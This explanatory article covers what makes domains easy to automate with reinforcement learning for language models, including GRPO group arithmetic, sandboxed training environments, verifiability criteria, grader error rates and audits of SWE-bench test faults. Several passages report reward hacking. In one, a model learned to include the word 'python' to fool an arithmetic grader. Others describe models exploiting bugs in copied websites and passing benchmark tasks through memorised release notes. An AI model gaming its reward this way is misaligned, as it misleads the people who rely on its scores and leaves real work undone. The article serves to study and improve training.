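# Which domains are easiest to automate with reinforcement learning

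## How does reinforcement learning train an AI to do a task?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely. In the 2010s, this method brought AI to human level and beyond at Go, Dota 2 and Atari games, as the policy analyst Helen Toner recounts in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. AI companies now use it to make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, better at writing software, solving mathematical problems and operating office programs.

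Reinforcement learning suits some kinds of work much better than others. It needs a great many attempts, which favours work that a computer can run and score without people. It increases whatever the score measures, so the score has to reflect the quality of the work. Automating the work also has to be worth more than the training costs. Much of the difference between domains, such as software and chemistry, comes from how well they meet these conditions.

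### Its place in the making of a language model

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, most of it written by people, adjusting the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Toner calls this a type of imitation learning because it pushes the model towards recreating the patterns in the text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and gives the model a problem to solve instead of a text to continue.

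OpenAI began the current wave of reasoning models in September 2024 with o1, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. By the end of 2025, nearly every other major lab had similar models, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained a pretrained model on problems with known answers but no worked solutions to copy. This raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

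The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison, called this kind of training the "de facto new major stage" in building a language model. It is still a major stage. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe DeepSeek's algorithm as the workhorse of current training for reasoning. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research organisation Epoch AI, report that the settings in which models practise have become central to how the leading laboratories train them.

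### Task, environment, attempt, grader, reward

One example of a task is finding and fixing a bug in a piece of software. The program's files are in a code repository, which also keeps the history of every change. Some of the project's unit tests are failing. A unit test is a short program that checks whether one part of the code gives the right output.

To turn this into training material, a developer needs an *environment*, which is the actions the model can take and whatever determines their effects. Here the environment consists of an operating system, a copy of the repository from before the repair, and tools for reading and editing files and running commands. The *task* is an instruction with a goal, such as "fix this bug so that the tests pass", set in that environment and paired with a grader. An *attempt*, or rollout, is one complete try, in which the model opens some files, changes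 some lines, perhaps runs the program, and stops. The *grader* is the program, model or person that scores the attempt, here a script that runs the tests. The *reward* is the score that the developer trains the model to increase. The simplest reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

Barber and Denain's first example of a task is the same kind of repair, and DeepSeek trained on about 8,000 such repairs taken from real problem reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. Such a reward is a *verifiable reward*, meaning that an automatic check computes it, for instance by running tests or comparing an answer with a known one. Graders can be faulty, and when a model earns a high reward without doing the intended work, researchers call it *reward hacking*.

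### One training step

At the start of each training step, the model attempts a handful of tasks many times each. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a recent training recipe that covers software agents, uses 16 tasks per step and 64 attempts at each, or 1,024 attempts in all. The model draws each token at random from a set of probabilities, so the same instruction can lead to different edits. The grader then scores every attempt.

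Next, the training procedure compares each attempt with the others in its group and changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. This makes tokens from attempts that beat the group's average more likely and tokens from the rest less likely. The next step starts with fresh attempts from the slightly changed model. In the experiment above, DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts.

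The size of each push comes from a formula that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced under the name group relative policy optimization, or GRPO:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread around their mean. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model to predict how well an attempt should go, then compares each attempt with that prediction. The second model is usually about as large as the first. GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average instead, so it needs much less memory and computation. Its full objective also limits how far one step can shift the probabilities and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

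Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at the bug and 4 of them pass the tests. The mean reward is 4/64 = 0.0625. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation for *k* successes in *G* attempts is √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, here √(4 × 60)/64, or about 0.242. A success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242 ≈ +3.87, and a failure has (0 − 0.0625)/0.242 ≈ −0.26. The procedure reinforces each success strongly and discourages each failure weakly. The advantages sum to zero over the whole group, since 4 × 3.87 and 60 × 0.26 are both about 15.5.

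The same arithmetic for other results in a group of 64:

| Successes | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.124 | +7.94 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 63 | 0.984 | 0.124 | +0.13 | −7.94 |
| 64 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The procedure gives each attempt a single advantage and applies it to every token in the attempt. If a successful repair included ten minutes of pointless searching, the searching is reinforced as much as the line that fixed the bug. These effects should tend to cancel out over many attempts, since pointless searching also occurs in failures, which is one reason the method needs so many.

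### Why the results have to be mixed

In the first and last rows of the table, either all 64 attempts fail or all 64 succeed, so every attempt has the same reward. Each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the task does not change the weights. No attempt did better than the others, so there is nothing to favour or avoid, and the computation used on the attempts does not improve the model.

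Bay and Yearick prove a more general version. For rewards of 0 and 1, a group's contribution to the update equals its standard deviation multiplied by a direction, which points from the average failed attempt towards the average successful one. An evenly split group has the largest standard deviation, 0.5. For the same direction, the group with 4 successes, whose standard deviation is 0.242, moves the model about half as far as an even split. A group with a single success moves it a quarter as far, even though that success has an advantage of +7.94.

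Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Dividing gives extra weight to very hard and very easy tasks, which some regard as a bias, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out. Without the division, the group with 4 successes moves the model only 23% as far as an evenly split group does, compared with 48% when the division is included. In both versions, a group whose attempts all succeed or all fail contributes nothing.

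How often a group's attempts all pass or all fail depends on the *pass rate*, the share of attempts at a task that succeed. If the pass rate is *p*, a group of *G* independent attempts is unanimous with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. *DAPO* (2025) deals with this waste by drawing extra tasks and discarding those with unanimous groups until the batch contains only mixed groups. Training with this filter reached the same performance sooner than training without it.

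Larger groups of attempts help with hard tasks. Bay and Yearick calculate that at a pass rate of 50%, a group needs 11 attempts to provide, on average, 95% of the signal that an unlimited number would give. At a pass rate of 5%, it needs 69 attempts.

### Why pretraining comes first

On a hard task, a group of attempts is useful only if the model succeeds at least once. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of including a success, so most groups are useful. At 0.1%, the chance is about 6%, and the developer would need about 16 groups, or more than a thousand attempts, to get one with a success. Doubling the group size to 128 raises these chances to about 92% and 12%.

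These numbers fit what people in the industry ask for. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed want a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A pass rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible, for example because the instructions leave out something the tests require. One founder would want a person to solve such a task blind before trusting it.

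A model with random weights has no realistic chance of writing a working code repair to learn from. If it picks from 100,000 possible tokens at each position, it will write one particular ten-token repair about once in 10^50 attempts. Even if many different repairs are acceptable, the odds barely improve. A model pretrained on large amounts of code and discussion of code will tend to open the relevant file and write something that at least resembles a repair, and occasionally the repair works. *DeepSeek-R1* explains its results the same way, saying that the pretraining text contained so much mathematics and code that the model could already produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select and strengthen the good ones.

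DeepSeek's results also suggest that how much a model gains from reinforcement learning depends on both its size and what it learned beforehand. In early experiments, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (another word for weights), and saw no meaningful gain on the AIME. Larger models improved substantially. Size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because DeepSeek later trained a different 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math, and it scored 22.3% on the same competition, compared with 7.9% for the version of Qwen2-Math tuned to follow instructions.

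Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested the extreme case, using a graph-search problem that their starting model never solved. They tried several published remedies, including more detailed rewards, incentives for varied attempts and better ways of assigning credit to individual steps, but none worked. When they added easier versions of the problem to the training set, without changing the algorithm, the model eventually solved the hard version too.

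Partial credit can also sometimes help a model learn tasks it initially never solves. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on programming tasks for which no attempt had ever passed all the tests, rewarding each attempt for the share of tests it passed. Failed attempts may pass different numbers of tests, so their rewards differ and the formula can use those differences to adjust the model. This reward alone soon stopped helping, when fewer than 1% of attempts were fully correct. But that progress was enough for a second phase with the all-or-nothing reward to work, and the model then solved nearly all of the tasks.

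That result bears on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model new abilities or only make it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training on one or a few graphics processors, takes the second view. A model with 14 billion parameters failed to learn to fix bugs in full repositories, and Verma turned to distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one. *RL Grokking Recipe* is evidence against the strict version of this view, since its model learned to solve tasks it had never solved before. Both results are consistent with the fact that a model can't learn from a task if all its attempts fail under the grader being used. It needs either a reward that gives those attempts different scores or an easier task on which its scores already vary.

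Developers therefore want tasks at many levels of difficulty. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. As the model improves on the easier tasks, it begins to occasionally solve ones it had always failed, and these start to provide a training signal. Once the pass rate on a task reaches about 70%, the developer might drop it for harder ones.

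## What makes an environment automated?

An *automated environment* is one that a computer can start, run, score and reset without a person, many copies at a time. DeepSeek could run 5.3 million attempts because none of them required human work. If each had taken a person one minute, the total would have been about 44 years of work for one full-time employee. A software repository meets these conditions almost completely. Other kinds of work often meet only some of them, and failing one can be enough to make training impractical.

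### The conditions one by one

Every attempt at a task has to start from the same state. If one attempt to fix a bug starts with a library missing, it will probably score below its group's average for a reason unrelated to the model's choices, and training will discourage whatever the model did. To keep the starting state identical, developers store an image, which is a saved copy of an operating system with the repository and its libraries installed. They launch as many containers as they need from the image, each of which behaves like a small separate computer, and delete them afterwards. Engineers call this kind of isolated, disposable environment a sandbox. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training models to write code, gives every attempt a new sandbox.

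In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that cleaning a used sandbox in Amazon's sandbox service is harder than replacing it. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, can return a repository to an earlier state, but it does not restore everything around the repository. The engineers saw test runs change installed packages, home directories, the time zone and running processes, so by default they grade each repair in a new container. They also graded 500 supposedly correct repairs, the reference answers to a standard set of bug-fixing tasks, under varying conditions. Fifteen passed under some conditions and failed under others, and for 11 of these, blocking outgoing internet traffic alone changed the result.

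An attempt also has to run from start to finish without a person. Toner points out that if people grade the attempts, the model gets only as many as the developer can pay graders for, and harder tasks need more specialised graders. The number of attempts is similarly limited if a person has to approve a step, answer a question or load a sample into a machine.

Attempts should be quick, and many should run at once. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform of about 160 machines that serves around 3 million sandboxes on a typical day and has run about 380,000 at the same time. At that peak, roughly 13 sandboxes shared each processor core. This works because a sandbox is idle most of the time while the model writes its next action. In a sample of Amazon's training runs, sandboxes were idle for this reason 74–91% of the time.

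Mistakes must do no lasting harm, because a model makes many of them in training. Huang and colleagues list corrupted file systems, exhausted memory and interference with other work on the same machine as possible harms. Deleting the sandbox undoes any damage that stayed inside it. Amazon's engineers found that damage might not have been contained in an earlier version of their service, because an unrelated program on the shared cluster could run commands inside the sandboxes. In a sandbox used for grading, the program could have changed the reward. The engineers now require a separate access token for each sandbox.

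The training environment also has to behave like the real one, or the model will learn habits that fail outside it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a team that at first isolated all its sandboxes with gVisor, a program that sits between a container and the Linux operating system and imitates part of Linux. The team then moved some of its workload to lightweight virtual machines, which behave more like real Linux.

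More realistic and more isolated environments tend to run slower and in smaller numbers. On DeepSeek's platform, one machine holds up to 3,200 containers but only 800 lightweight virtual machines. Full virtual machines, which the platform uses for Android and programs with graphics, need even more resources. Developers therefore choose the setting that needs the fewest resources while still being realistic enough for the task.

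### Karpathy's three properties and Wei's five criteria

Karpathy gives a shorter list in *Verifiability*. The environment has to be *resettable*, so that a new attempt can start; *efficient*, so that the model can make many attempts; and *rewardable*, so that an automatic process can score each one. He compares AI with the computers of the 1980s, which automated work that programmers could specify as fixed rules, such as typing and bookkeeping. He thinks the best predictor of what AI can automate now is whether a computer can verify the work, since that determines how much an AI can practise it.

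The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the observation that some solutions are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku is an example. His verifier's law holds that the ease of training an AI to solve a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five criteria:

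- *objective truth*: everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- *fast to verify*: checking a solution takes a few seconds
- *scalable to verify*: many checks can run at once
- *low noise*: the result of the check follows the quality of the solution closely
- *continuous reward*: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem

Some of these properties belong to the environment and others to the reward. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on training environments, formally separates the environment from the task, which includes the reward, the starting state and the end point of an attempt. Neither definition includes speed, because the theory measures an attempt in steps, not hours. In practice, speed depends on the systems that run and score the attempts, so the table below groups it with the environment.

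| Property | Proposed by | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Resettable | Karpathy | Environment |
| Efficient | Karpathy | Environment |
| Rewardable | Karpathy | Reward |
| Fast to verify | Wei | Environment (time spent on scoring) |
| Scalable to verify | Wei | Environment (number of copies) |
| Objective truth | Wei | Reward |
| Low noise | Wei | Reward |
| Continuous reward | Wei | Reward |

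Wei's criteria all concern how to check a solution. They don't cover how long the model needs to produce one, or whether it can go back and try again. Yet he treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to create a training environment. The two differ in sales, where it is easy to check whether a customer signed the contract, but a model can't approach the same customer 64 times from the same starting point. Karpathy's "resettable" criterion covers this case. His list is weaker than Wei's on the reward, since "rewardable" requires only an automatic score, not an accurate one.

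Toner distinguishes between whether a question has a definite answer and whether an answer is easy to check. Whether a particular series of reactions produces a particular substance has a definite answer, but finding out takes a real experiment. In Wei's terms, the question meets the criterion of objective truth but not the one for speed. A poem that has to fit certain constraints has no single correct version, but checking the constraints is fairly easy. In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI trained a model on tasks with similarly checkable constraints, such as writing an answer of a set length or avoiding certain keywords.

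### How well does verifier's law hold up?

Taken literally, "proportional" means that a task twice as verifiable is twice as easy to train on, but Wei gives no units or measurements for either quantity. "Verifier's rule", which the index page of his blog uses for the same essay, is a better name than "verifier's law".

His main evidence is that most of the benchmarks (standard tests of AI) that researchers have proposed are easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. There are therefore few such benchmarks to compare with, and it's impossible to tell from the record how much difference verifiability made. There is also no good data on the resources needed for checking. The post *please measure verification burden* calls for researchers to measure them in tokens, money or time, and describes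 the existing figures for human work at companies that write machine-checked proofs as anecdotes with enormous margins of error.

One result is proportional, but it applies to selection rather than training. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) considers a checker that scores *N* candidate solutions and picks the highest-scoring one. If *ρ* is the correlation between the checker's scores and the true quality, the expected gain is *ρ* times the gain from a perfect checker. In a simulation with 4,096 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the checker achieved 50.2% of the perfect checker's gain. This supports a proportional role for low noise, one of Wei's criteria, when the candidates are fixed. During training the candidates change, and the model can learn to produce solutions that the checker overrates.

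Another objection is that checking a solution is not generally easier than producing one. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the opposite intuition to the class NP, which is roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is unsurprising that checking is the easier part there. The post's counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

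Several commenters thought that this mattered little in practice. One argued that people who delegate work don't have to accept borderline cases. If they ask for a program that stops and can't assess the one they receive, they can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Another said that the writer should have to supply a proof with the program, which would make checking easy. A further reply objected that sending work back does little to protect against an adversary looking for cases that fool the checker. By the same reasoning, reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to find every error. The commenters also discussed software security, where it is much harder to confirm that there are no flaws than to confirm one that someone has already pointed out.

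Both sides of this exchange apply to reinforcement learning. A developer can set the grader to give zero to any attempt it can't confirm, and the model will tend to produce work that is easy to confirm. But training also strengthens any error the grader misses, so over millions of attempts it acts much like an adversary. The Qwen Team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that for today's coding models, checking a solution reliably has become harder than generating one. Tests take little compute to run, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. The team also found that no fixed reward stayed effective as the model improved. If that is right, a task's verifiability depends partly on the model's ability, which a law about tasks alone leaves out.

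For an automated environment, though, whether checking is fast matters more than whether it is easier than producing. Wei's examples show this. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, but a computer does either in a fraction of a second, so a developer could train a model on many such sums. A bridge takes years to build and perhaps a week to inspect, but a week per attempt would still be far too slow for training.

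Developers can often make solutions easier to check by doing some work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a programming problem. He also expects AI to be able to solve physical optimisation problems eventually, such as finding the best catalyst for a reaction or the fastest shape for a car, provided that people design systems to measure the results quickly and at scale. This depends mostly on that condition, and the rule is of little use for prediction where no such system exists yet.

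### How many attempts fit into a day

Speed and the number of copies together determine how much practice a model gets:

$$\text{attempts per day} = \frac{\text{parallel copies} \times 24\ \text{hours}}{\text{duration of one attempt in hours}}$$

If 1,000 containers each run software repair attempts that last 30 minutes, they allow 1,000 × 24 / 0.5 = 48,000 attempts a day. A laboratory bench that handles 96 samples at once and needs a full day for each cycle allows 96, so the containers allow 500 times as many. Both cases are invented, but the sizes are not unusually large.

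| | 1,000 containers, 30 minutes | 96 samples, one day |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per day | 48,000 | 96 |
| Time for one training step of 1,024 attempts | about half an hour | about 11 days |
| Time for 5.3 million attempts | about 111 days | about 150 years |

Real software systems can be much larger than this example. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, or about 220,000 a day. There were fewer attempts than sandboxes because each repair normally needs a second sandbox for grading.

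Doubling the number of copies isn't equivalent to halving the duration in training, although it is in the formula. Each step should use attempts by the latest version of the model, so the next step can't start until those attempts finish. If attempts take half an hour, training can complete at most 48 steps a day, however many containers the developer rents. With a one-day cycle, it can complete only one step a day, and the 10,400 steps of DeepSeek's experiment would take 28 years, even with an unlimited number of benches.

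The formula also gives only an upper limit, because the model needs time on expensive processors to write its actions. Amazon's figures for waiting suggest that writing actions often limits software training more than the containers do. *LEGO-RL* found that the model's work on the task took most of an attempt's time, while preparing the sandbox and checking the result took relatively little on average. In laboratory work, the model would instead have to wait for the samples.

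### Why training can favour quick actions

Developers can avoid some of the waiting with asynchronous training, which updates the model's weights while slower attempts are still running. This keeps the processors busy, but it can bias what the model learns.

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, studied this in a setting where actions differ greatly in length. Their model wrote programs that train small prediction systems, and some of those programs ran for less than a second while others took much longer. In their simplified account, the number of samples of an action *x* that the system collects in a period *T* is

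$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

where π(*x*) is the probability that the model chooses the action and Δ*t*ₓ is the time that the action takes. Suppose the model chooses equally often between a one-minute program and a ten-minute program. In 1,000 minutes, the formula gives 500 samples of the quick program and 50 of the slow one. If both have the same advantage, the quick program gets ten times as much reinforcement.

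The formula probably overstates the effect in a long run. A worker that finished every program before choosing the next would eventually complete both kinds equally often. The bias arises when slow programs hit a time limit, or when the system updates the model on whichever programs have finished.

The effect was still visible in the experiments. On a text-classification task, the model settled on a simple statistical method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower method scored 0.65. Yang and colleagues then multiplied each update by the duration of the action, which cancels the Δ*t*ₓ in the formula. With this correction, the model found slower and better programs on some tasks. Its best solutions improved by 3.85% on average, a modest gain measured with one small model on 12 tasks. Running times still fell during training, because good programs also tended to be fast.

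Developers of larger models have met the same problem with whole attempts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that short attempts finish first and dominate the early batches. DeepSeek's remedies include discarding some of these early attempts and limiting how many attempts from each collection of tasks run at once. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) instead describes generating several times as many attempts as a batch needs before the first update, then sorting them by length and taking one from each length group. *DORA* (2026) argues that discarding the slowest attempts does not solve the problem, because it removes long chains of reasoning that the model most needs to learn from and distorts the group averages that GRPO uses.

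These corrections make slow attempts count properly once they finish, but the attempts still take as long. Even within an automated domain, a model therefore gets more practice on the parts that take minutes than on the parts that take days.

### Copies of websites and office software

Much office work happens in software that a developer can't freely reset. On a real travel website, prices change between attempts and a mistaken booking costs money. The owner may also object. Barber and Denain note that Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site. Developers therefore build copies of the software, which makes an environment for this work harder to automate than a code repository but easier than a laboratory.

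One of Barber and Denain's examples is a copy of Airbnb with realistic listings, prices and search filters. The model receives a structured description of the page and responds by clicking or typing. A task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. The developer wrote the listings, so the grader can be given the correct answer. In a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, which financial professionals use to look up market data, the model might calculate the five-year growth rates of several companies. In a copy of Excel, it might build a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a finished one. Companies also copy workplace software such as Slack, for messaging, and SAP, for managing a business's accounts and operations. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, so the work of building it is spread across them.

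Such copies meet most of the conditions well. They start from a known state, need no person and harm nobody when the model makes a mistake. But *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) points out that simulated software leaves out hidden state, real side effects and some of the real application's responses. For example, a copied expense system may accept a form that the real one would send to a manager, who would ask for a receipt. Running the real software avoids this problem, but running it in thousands of separate sandboxes is expensive.

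A researcher at an AI laboratory told Barber and Denain that there are good reasons to use copies, but that many developers have an AI quickly write "a buggy website which isn't useful". Bugs can damage training in several ways. If the date filter on the copied travel site doesn't work, an attempt that uses it correctly can fail, and training will discourage the right behaviour. If the bug makes every attempt fail, the task provides no training signal. The model may also learn a workaround that is useless on the real site, or learn to exploit the bug for a high score.

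Developers can catch some of these faults before training by checking that a solution known to be correct passes and that doing nothing fails. Yan and colleagues ran these checks on software repair tasks and rejected two in which an empty repair had passed the tests. A copied website needs the same checks, as well as a review by someone who knows the real product well enough to notice what is missing.

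## When does a high reward mean the work was done well?

A fully automated environment can still score work wrongly, as with the copied website's broken date filter or the empty repairs that passed their tests.

### Two grading errors and coverage

A *representative reward* is high when, and only when, the work would satisfy the people who need it. A grader can make two kinds of error: passing bad work (a *false positive*) and failing good work (a *false negative*). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the false-positive rate as the share of incorrect attempts that earn a reward, and the false-negative rate as the share of correct attempts that don't. If the two rates add up to 100%, correct and incorrect attempts are equally likely to earn a reward, so the reward contains no information about quality.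 Any grader can make both errors, including software tests, rubric graders and computed stand-ins for chemical experiments.

The third requirement is *coverage*, meaning that the training tasks resemble the real mix of work. Even a perfect grader scores only the tasks in the training set, so a model that practises only on clearly described bugs can earn full marks and still be poor at working out what a customer wants. A developer can check every grader and still miss a gap like this, because coverage depends on the whole set of tasks.

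### Why hard tasks need stricter graders

Suppose 2% of a model's attempts at a task are good, and the grader rewards 95% of good attempts and 2% of bad ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 200 are good, and the grader rewards 190 of them. It also rewards 196 of the 9,800 bad attempts. Only 190 of the 386 rewarded attempts, or about 49%, are therefore good.

In general, if *p* is the true pass rate, *a* the share of good work that the grader passes and *b* the share of bad work that it passes, then

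$$\text{share of rewarded attempts that are good} = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

The table keeps *a* at 95%. The middle column uses the example's grader, and the last column gives the highest false-positive rate at which 90% of rewarded attempts would still be good.

| True pass rate | Good share of rewarded attempts, if the grader passes 2% of bad work | False-positive rate needed for a 90% good share |
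|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 49% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 84% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 95% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 98% | 10.6% |

Hard tasks need stricter graders because bad attempts far outnumber good ones. If 2% of attempts are good, and a grader passes 95% of the good ones and 2% of the bad ones, then 49% of the attempts it passes are good. Passing every good attempt would raise that share only to 51%, while halving the false-positive rate to 1% would raise it to 66%.

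False positives can also make an impossible task look merely difficult. If no attempt can succeed but the grader passes 2% of bad work, the measured pass rate is 2%, roughly the minimum that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees use for choosing tasks.

Some developers also collect successful attempts and train a model to imitate them. With the grader in the example, about half of the collected attempts would be bad. Reinforcement learning can tolerate more errors than imitation can, because it also learns from failed attempts.

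### Random errors and errors a model can learn

A good attempt in the example is 47.5 times as likely to earn a reward as a bad one. If the grader's errors are random, the wrongly rewarded attempts have little in common, and their effects on the model tend to cancel out over many groups. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, give the strength of the remaining signal as

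$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

Here *J* is 1 − 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.93. In the version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, the average update points in the same direction as with a perfect grader and is 93% as large, whatever the pass rate. But on a hard task, good attempts are so rare that the developer needs many more groups before the signal stands out from the errors.

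In one of the surveyed experiments, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Their model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Another model collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30%, so the formula does not guarantee that training will work.

Grading errors do much more harm when the model can learn to cause them. In another experiment, a grader for arithmetic problems accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct grader. When the grader accepted the word only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. In the worked example, if all 196 wrongly rewarded attempts used one shortcut that always worked, training would strengthen that shortcut at least as much as the good work.

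*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that errors in software tests are not random, because a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time. It compares training on the original tests of MBPP, a collection of short programming problems with about three tests each, with training on roughly a hundred generated tests per problem. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests inflated the reward during training but did not change accuracy on separate problems, and that the wrongly rewarded share did not grow over 800 steps. The mistakes that got through probably differed from one problem to the next, so the model had no general trick to learn.

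False negatives mostly slow learning, although they can also lower the final result. In an audit of 226,000 mathematics answers that a rule-based grader had rejected, 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed from the expected answer only in language, format or notation. Models sometimes adapt to such errors. For example, one model answered in Chinese when its grader rejected correct answers in English. False positives seem to do more harm. In a programming experiment with *J* fixed at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a correct grader.

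### How tests grade a repair

SWE-bench, a benchmark published in 2023, grades software repairs with tests. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, someone reported a fault and a contributor fixed it in a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers review before merging. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests.

A repair succeeds only if it passes every test in two sets. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The PASS_TO_PASS tests already pass on the old code and will fail if the repair breaks something they cover.

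Suppose a shop's program wrongly charges for delivery on empty orders, and a model is asked to fix it. One test, which fails before the repair and must pass afterwards, checks that an empty order costs nothing. The model could pass that test by making every delivery free, but it would then fail the tests for ordinary orders, which must keep passing. But if none of those tests includes a heavy parcel, a repair that miscalculates the charge for heavy parcels will still earn the full reward.

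### How often the tests are wrong

OpenAI tried to remove faulty problems from SWE-bench in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company published a selection of 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Many faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 of these problems, or 27.6% of the set, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

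- In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. One project's tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't ask for. One pull request had fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.
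- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose problems that a capable model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, were faulty.

In training, a model may fail every attempt at a task with such tests and learn nothing, or it may pass because it remembers the project. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning included a required setting that the task didn't mention, which the model recalled from the software's later release notes. Rewarding such an attempt would strengthen the model's recall of that project more than its skill at repairing code.

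OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In July 2026, it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of them. AI agents then reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. Neither review looked closely at the 445 tasks the filter had passed, so both could have missed faults there.

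The Pro audit also found false positives, where tests check too little and so can pass an incomplete repair. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the share was 4.1% in the agent review. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find many such cases because it covered problems that a model tended to fail.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for false positives by writing stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. They ran these on repairs that had passed the original tests, taken from 30 leading systems. Of these repairs, 19.78% failed the new tests, and the top system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

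Training sets have similar faults. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks for training, and found that 55% of the tasks it judged had a test that rejected correct repairs. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. Selecting tasks by pass rate did not produce this gain. That filter removes tasks on which every attempt gets the same score, but it keeps tasks on which some correct repairs pass and others fail. Those are the tasks where the errors affect training.

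### Would maintainers accept the code?

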